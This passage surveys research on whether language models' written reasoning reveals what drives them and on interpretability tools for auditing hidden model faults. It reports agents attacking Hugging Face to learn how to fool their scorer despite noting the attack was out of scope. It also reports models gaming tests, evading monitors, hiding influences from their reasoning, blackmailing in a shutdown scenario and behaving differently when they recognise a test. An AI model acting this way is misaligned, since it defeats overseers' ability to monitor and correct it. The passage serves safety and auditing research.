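The acknowledgment rate is the number of switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, divided by the total number of switches. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's 35,856 hinted questions produced 10,276 switches, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The table shows eight of the 12 models. The first column is based on another language model's judgments, and the other two are based on a keyword search, which is less precise.

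| Model | Reasoning acknowledges depending on the hint | Reasoning contains a keyword from the hint | Final answer contains one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
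| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Averaged over all 12 models, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually miss the hint. Young thinks the models suppress the information in their answers. They may also have left it out because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for anything else.

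These rates vary between studies of the same model, so they are not fixed properties of the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for it and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young used more explicit hints and more lenient judging than Chen and colleagues, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

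The way acknowledgements are judged can by itself change the measured rate a lot. Young also tried a method that counts any recognisable mention of the hint as an acknowledgement and sends only unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor's hint, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. If a model mentions the professor, says it will check and then argues for C, this method counts that as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge might not, because the reasoning didn't present the hint as the cause of the answer.

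The kind of hint also affected how often models acknowledged it, but model size made little difference. With the stricter judge, models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, and 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

Two further results suggest that people can't rely on a model's reasoning to include everything that matters. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that made them exploit hints more, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint in a question while writing that they saw none.

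Some researchers object to the test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider option C and find an argument for it that the model finds persuasive. The chain of thought would then omit the hint but correctly describe the rest of the model's reasoning. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without them.

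### Enough information to catch bad behaviour

Someone overseeing a model doesn't need a complete account of its calculation. If a model is repairing a program and writes in its reasoning that it would be easier to make the test always pass, that line is enough to warn the overseer, even if the reasoning leaves out many other influences. Researchers call this weaker property monitorability, the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict something specific about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cheat.

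A chain of thought can therefore do badly on hint tests and still be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) cites work at OpenAI in which monitors reliably caught leading models cheating on coding tasks. It also cites mixed results for catching models that deliberately underperform.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such differences by whether a task needs written reasoning. A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Following a hint takes so little work that the model can do it without writing anything down. A long calculation may not fit into one pass, in which case the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. Bürger and colleagues report that monitoring worked perfectly or almost perfectly in the experiments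 by Emmons and colleagues where the written reasoning was necessary.

Bürger and colleagues then showed that necessary reasoning can still leave out important influences. They gave models difficult tasks, such as choosing between ten thyroid diagnoses, and ran each case many times with and without one fact about the patient. They compared how often the reasoning used the fact with the smallest share of correct answers it must have influenced:

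R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. If a model is right 50% of the time when the file includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, R is 0.2, so sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. If the reasoning uses sex in only 2% of those answers, the monitorability score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. The score can't exceed 1.

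To make sure the reasoning was necessary, the researchers counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. In a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct thyroid diagnoses, and a note about the thyroid drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never presented either as a factor in its reasoning.

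The researchers also checked whether these facts affected the answer only at the end of the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, found the point where its answer stopped changing, and added the fact there. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the drug note, so the facts seem to have acted mostly by influencing the reasoning before that point.

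Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes monitorable when the bad behaviour needs many consecutive steps. A model that plans a complicated fraud has to work out the plan somewhere. A slight preference for applicants outside district D can affect a judgement without appearing in the reasoning, so the auditor should keep submitting paired applications even when the reasoning looks innocent. The evidence comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. Another weakness is that a model could get the maximum score by naming every fact in the file as an influence.

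### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds. Intervention tests make a change, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which solution the model used. Outcome tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable fact about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

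OpenAI's charts score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether models tailor their judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

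OpenAI found that developers can make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. It calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Asking the model afterwards whether it had used the hint or done anything suspicious also helped, especially when the original reasoning was short. The model's reasoning about that question was more useful for monitoring than its reply alone, which is another reason not to rely on after-the-fact explanations.

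### Why graders shouldn't see the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, automated graders score a model's outputs, and training makes highly scored behaviour more common. Suppose a grader lowers the score because of the remark about making the test always pass. The score can recover if the model stops cheating, or if it keeps cheating but leaves out the remark. The second outcome is worse than not penalising the remark at all, because the monitor can no longer use the remark to detect the cheating.

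OpenAI therefore says that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning in this kind of training, and describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think without being punished. This rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* disclosed that graders had seen some of the reasoning while the company trained models it later released. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of harm to monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

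Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it monitorable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so pressure on one may affect the other. In 2025, OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, but warned that much larger runs might give a different result.

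### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported on 3 September 2026 that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The model's system card, a longer safety document, calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

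OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, largely in tests that instructed it to do so. But these instructions don't explain the whole decline, because the company's standard monitorability tests also show a decrease, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

OpenAI argues that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the system that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Tools that read a model's internal activations are one candidate.

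Changes in how developers build models could make them even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can run text through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. The model can then do more steps between tokens, so fewer tasks need written reasoning. The experts feared that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, but they didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

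Outsiders can check for such a decline only if companies publish comparable results. OpenAI has released test data and code, and has added monitorability results to the system cards of earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly report on five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so if several fail together, the earliest failure in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down.

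### Reading the reasoning behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had written, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

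Over six days at OpenAI, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning. One of their questions was why roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents might have been trying to steal the answers to their tasks, or to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

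The researchers had other AI agents label every motive in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labelling agents listed information about the scorer as a motive in 97 cases, solutions or other agents' records in 89, wider access to infrastructure or login details in 66, and helping other agents in 21. When they had to pick a main motive, they chose information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives this as the most common reason too.

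The researchers acknowledged that these figures are uncertain. They didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. If a fifth of the "scorer" labels should have been "solutions or records", the split would be 48 to 42 instead of 60 to 30. The 100 agents all joined within one hour, so they may not represent those that joined at other times.

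The labelling agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and people could not have read them all in the time available.

The evidence is stronger on whether the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. In the transcripts the researchers sampled for this question, agents often stated outright in their reasoning that it did. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The researchers found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test.

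The researchers couldn't test the motive by experiment, because OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents. With access to it, they could have told new agents exactly how the scorer worked and seen whether those agents still joined a simulated attack. They could still compare the reasoning with the agents' earlier behaviour. Before the attack, most of the activity on the agents' message board had gone into projects to get cheating past the scorer, as one would expect if the motive in the reasoning was real.

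## Looking inside language models for safety problems

A language model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, as when a patient's sex affected thyroid diagnoses. The influence may still be detectable in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. An investigator who could read these numbers might notice that a lender's model responds to an applicant's address. But every layer of a large model computes thousands of activations per token. Although weight-sparse transformers are designed to be easier to read, investigators need tools to translate the activations of ordinary models.

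### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one property that the investigator has chosen. To build one, the investigator fits a simple classifier to the activations for texts with and without the property, much as TCAV does for images. The finished probe takes a list of activations h and returns a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose there are only two activations, and a probe for "the applicant lives in district D" has the weights w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If an applicant's file produces h = (1.5, 0.5), then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe's estimated probability that the applicant lives in district D is 82%.

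This result shows that the activations contain information about the address, not that the model uses it. A probe might detect the address even if the model ignored it, because the address is written in the file. To find out whether the address affects the decision, the investigator still has to change it and run the model again.

A probe can also learn a shortcut. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in format, for example in whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect the brackets, so the researchers removed such differences.

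They then tested the probes on prompts from other collections, some of which included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards). Other prompts contained harmful text but asked only for synonyms of its key words. The probes were nearly perfect even on these. They also take little compute to run, so a developer could use them to monitor a model's conversations. But each probe detects only the property that someone thought of and collected examples for.

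### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ, which can't be negative, is how strongly the feature is active. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its size.

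For example, suppose h = (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together reproduce h exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, and the third does so alone with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for using the first two and 0.5 for using the third, so training favours the third.

The investigator gets a list of active features for each token. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The label is a guess, and the features may not match the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

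Smith and colleagues hoped that a classifier built from a few sparse autoencoder features would work better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to learn quirks of the training prompts. A classifier using a single feature could not fit the training prompts. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

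The features helped the team notice the brackets and other differences in format. The ordinary probes then benefited from the corrected data, which may have made the comparison slightly unfair. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at spotting such problems.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This would explain the Google DeepMind result, since those researchers already knew they were looking for harmful intent. Auditors often don't know what to look for, so the argument needs a test in which the investigator doesn't know the fault in advance.

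### Turning activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" The question can suggest an answer that the activations don't support. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' test scores by as much as 10%. When the researchers asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason about memorable brand names.

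Their main method avoids the question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, V, takes the activations for one token and writes a short description. The second, R, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description scores well if it contains what R needs to rebuild h. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the two models were not exchanging a hidden code.

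This training doesn't reward true statements, however, and the descriptions often contain false ones. A description for a text about Korean historical records named a specific historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims were more likely to be right if they recurred in the descriptions of several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text the model had read, so it is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model was planning.

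Researchers at Anthropic introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. It produces a list of words instead of sentences. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations h would change the last layer's activations, for the same token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

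J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

Multiplying the activations h by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations tend to make the model write, now or later. In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the model was still reading this sentence, the highest-scoring tokens included "unsafe" and "dangerous". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, they included "safe".

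The lens can miss ideas that take more than one token to express, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. According to the paper, well-practised behaviour may also not show up in the output. For example, a lender's model might penalise applicants for their address so automatically that no related word appears on the list.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers test whether tools like these help investigators by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with the version of Claude that pursued high ratings from the automatic scorers used in its training. The model's training data included invented documents that described odd scoring patterns, such as higher ratings for recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues wanted to know whether investigators could find the model's goal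 by questioning it or had to look inside it.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoder features among other techniques, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. In a follow-up study, Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents that had a sparse autoencoder. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's own training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. The features may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for text that revealed the objective.

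Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a newer agent. With their natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause without any training data. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed the added chocolate, and read descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases in the scorers. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

Agents that could search only the earliest training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The first group found the invented documents almost immediately, while the second mostly searched the later data, where they expected to find the cause of the fault.

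Two details weaken the result. Natural language autoencoders that read a later layer never mentioned the scorers, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer could have missed the objective. The researchers also changed the earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules had undervalued. They checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports.

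The Jacobian lens also showed signs of the objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

### An investigating agent and 56 faulty models

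One model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested tools on 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is generous because a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was correct.

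| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Dictating the first words of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
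| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model write something other than a normal reply, without looking inside it, and the helper tries many varied prompts. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the tools that look inside a model helped. When the models had to write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated staff from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

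Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate hardly changed for models that had learned from example conversations (33.5% to 34.4%). For the models that were most resistant to questioning, internal tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

Sparse autoencoders added little for most models of any type. This counts against Peng and colleagues' view that they help find something unknown, which was the agent's task. They did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI policy. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

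### Good evidence that the agent did not use

A tool could also produce useful evidence without helping the agent find the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

First, the agent often didn't use a good tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool, the agent never tried it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. This explains why the same tools worked much better when a helper wrote the prompts.

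The agent could also follow poor evidence and stop looking for better evidence. When it read the summaries of test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual. It became better at finding models that agree with users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals (37 instead of 60). Changing a model's activations to make it more honest often made the model report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

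Finally, the agent could see the evidence but fail to work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The data scientists who saw the spike at age 38 and decided it made sense had a similar problem.

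A new tool therefore needs to be tested with the investigator who will use it, because checking its output alone doesn't show whether the investigator will find the fault. The gap may narrow with a more capable agent than the small one in this study.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

In all these audits, researchers had deliberately trained the faults into the models. A fault in a real model may emerge gradually from a huge amount of ordinary data and might leave a fainter trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a fault gets into a model affects how easy it is to find.

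Researchers gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used several training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Results from tools that examine a model's internals still varied widely with the training method. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had been trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into a model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise.

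A tool's success on one planted fault may depend more on how the researchers planted it than on how good the tool is. We can't infer from the study how much harder real faults are to find, because its models had only about a billion parameters and their planted faults were trivial.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied faults that nobody had planted. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma model to explain a script that contained this function:

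randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For randomNum(10, 2) the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating agent renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the error.

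The researchers collected many such cases and asked other AI agents to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, and others could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions. The result deserves some weight because several of the researchers had helped develop the tools.

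Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier to find because they often show up in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word that nobody mentioned. The cause of a natural fault is usually part of the prompt itself, like the name "max". The tools' explanations tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. In cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's explanations stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

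Another limit of the test is that the agents could read the whole conversation, which usually contained the cause, so the tools had little chance to add anything. They might be more useful when the cause isn't visible in the text. But when testing an edit can answer the question, that is better than using any of these tools. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one to two dollars.

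Planted faults are still useful because they are the only faults for which researchers know the right answer in advance. If the objection is right, researchers learn more when a tool fails to find them than when it succeeds.

### What internal evidence adds before a release

Developers also use tools to look inside models they are about to release, when they don't already know the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using these tools for questions such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it in its output, and their statements about how far to trust the results are mostly hedged.

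Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations showed that it treated the user as a native speaker of that language long before it answered. This led Anthropic's researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated answer, and they confirmed it by finding such examples. However, Karvonen and colleagues reviewed this and three similar published cases and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

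Evidence from inside a model may matter more when the model passes a safety test. One test measures whether an AI assistant will blackmail an executive after learning from emails that the executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in 180 runs, but the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt.

After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words from the activations, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and in most of the others it still refused and gave ethical reasons. The original score of zero had therefore overstated how safely the model would behave if it believed the situation was real, though recognising the test was only part of why it behaved well.

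Other models may recognise a test without writing that they have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder to Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They used it to describe 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model recognised a test. On ten of the evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

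These figures are hard to interpret on their own. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, or 4%, which is close to the 5% threshold. Even if only one description in 1,000 were wrong, a transcript with 50 descriptions would have about a 5% chance of a false flag (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and it fell or stayed the same when they made test prompts more realistic. A developer can use it to choose between two versions of a test, but not to estimate how often a model recognises a test.

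### The access an outside auditor needs

Submitting paired files and reading the answers is enough for an auditor who already suspects a penalty for district D, but not for one who has no particular suspicion.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full control over prompts and how an answer begins | Use the best tools in AuditBench |
| Training data | Trace a behaviour to its cause, as with the answers in Russian |
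| Activations | Run probes, sparse autoencoders and activation describers |
| The parameters, or permission to train copies | Build an activation describer for this particular model |
| An earlier version of the model | See what training changed |

Auditors should get control over prompts first, because it produced the largest gains in AuditBench and reveals less about the model than sharing its parameters would. They need more than an ordinary chat window, since the best tool has the model continue plain text outside the chat format. But in a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

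Szablewski and colleagues found that tools for looking inside a model generally worked best when they could compare its activations with those of the earlier model it came from. They point out that many leading models have no obvious version to compare with. Developers could help by keeping copies from several stages of training and letting auditors use them.

People who are allowed to train a copy of a model may also be able to reveal faults directly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adjusts a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed collection of examples. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours without using the situations that normally trigger them. The paper says the method still needs to be compared with other ways of auditing.

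If a developer won't hand over the parameters, it could run the auditor's tools itself. The auditor would then have to make sure that the results came from the model the developer is releasing. A trial on a copy with a planted fault that only the auditor knows about would also help. If the tools miss that fault, their failure to find one in the real model is little evidence that it has none.
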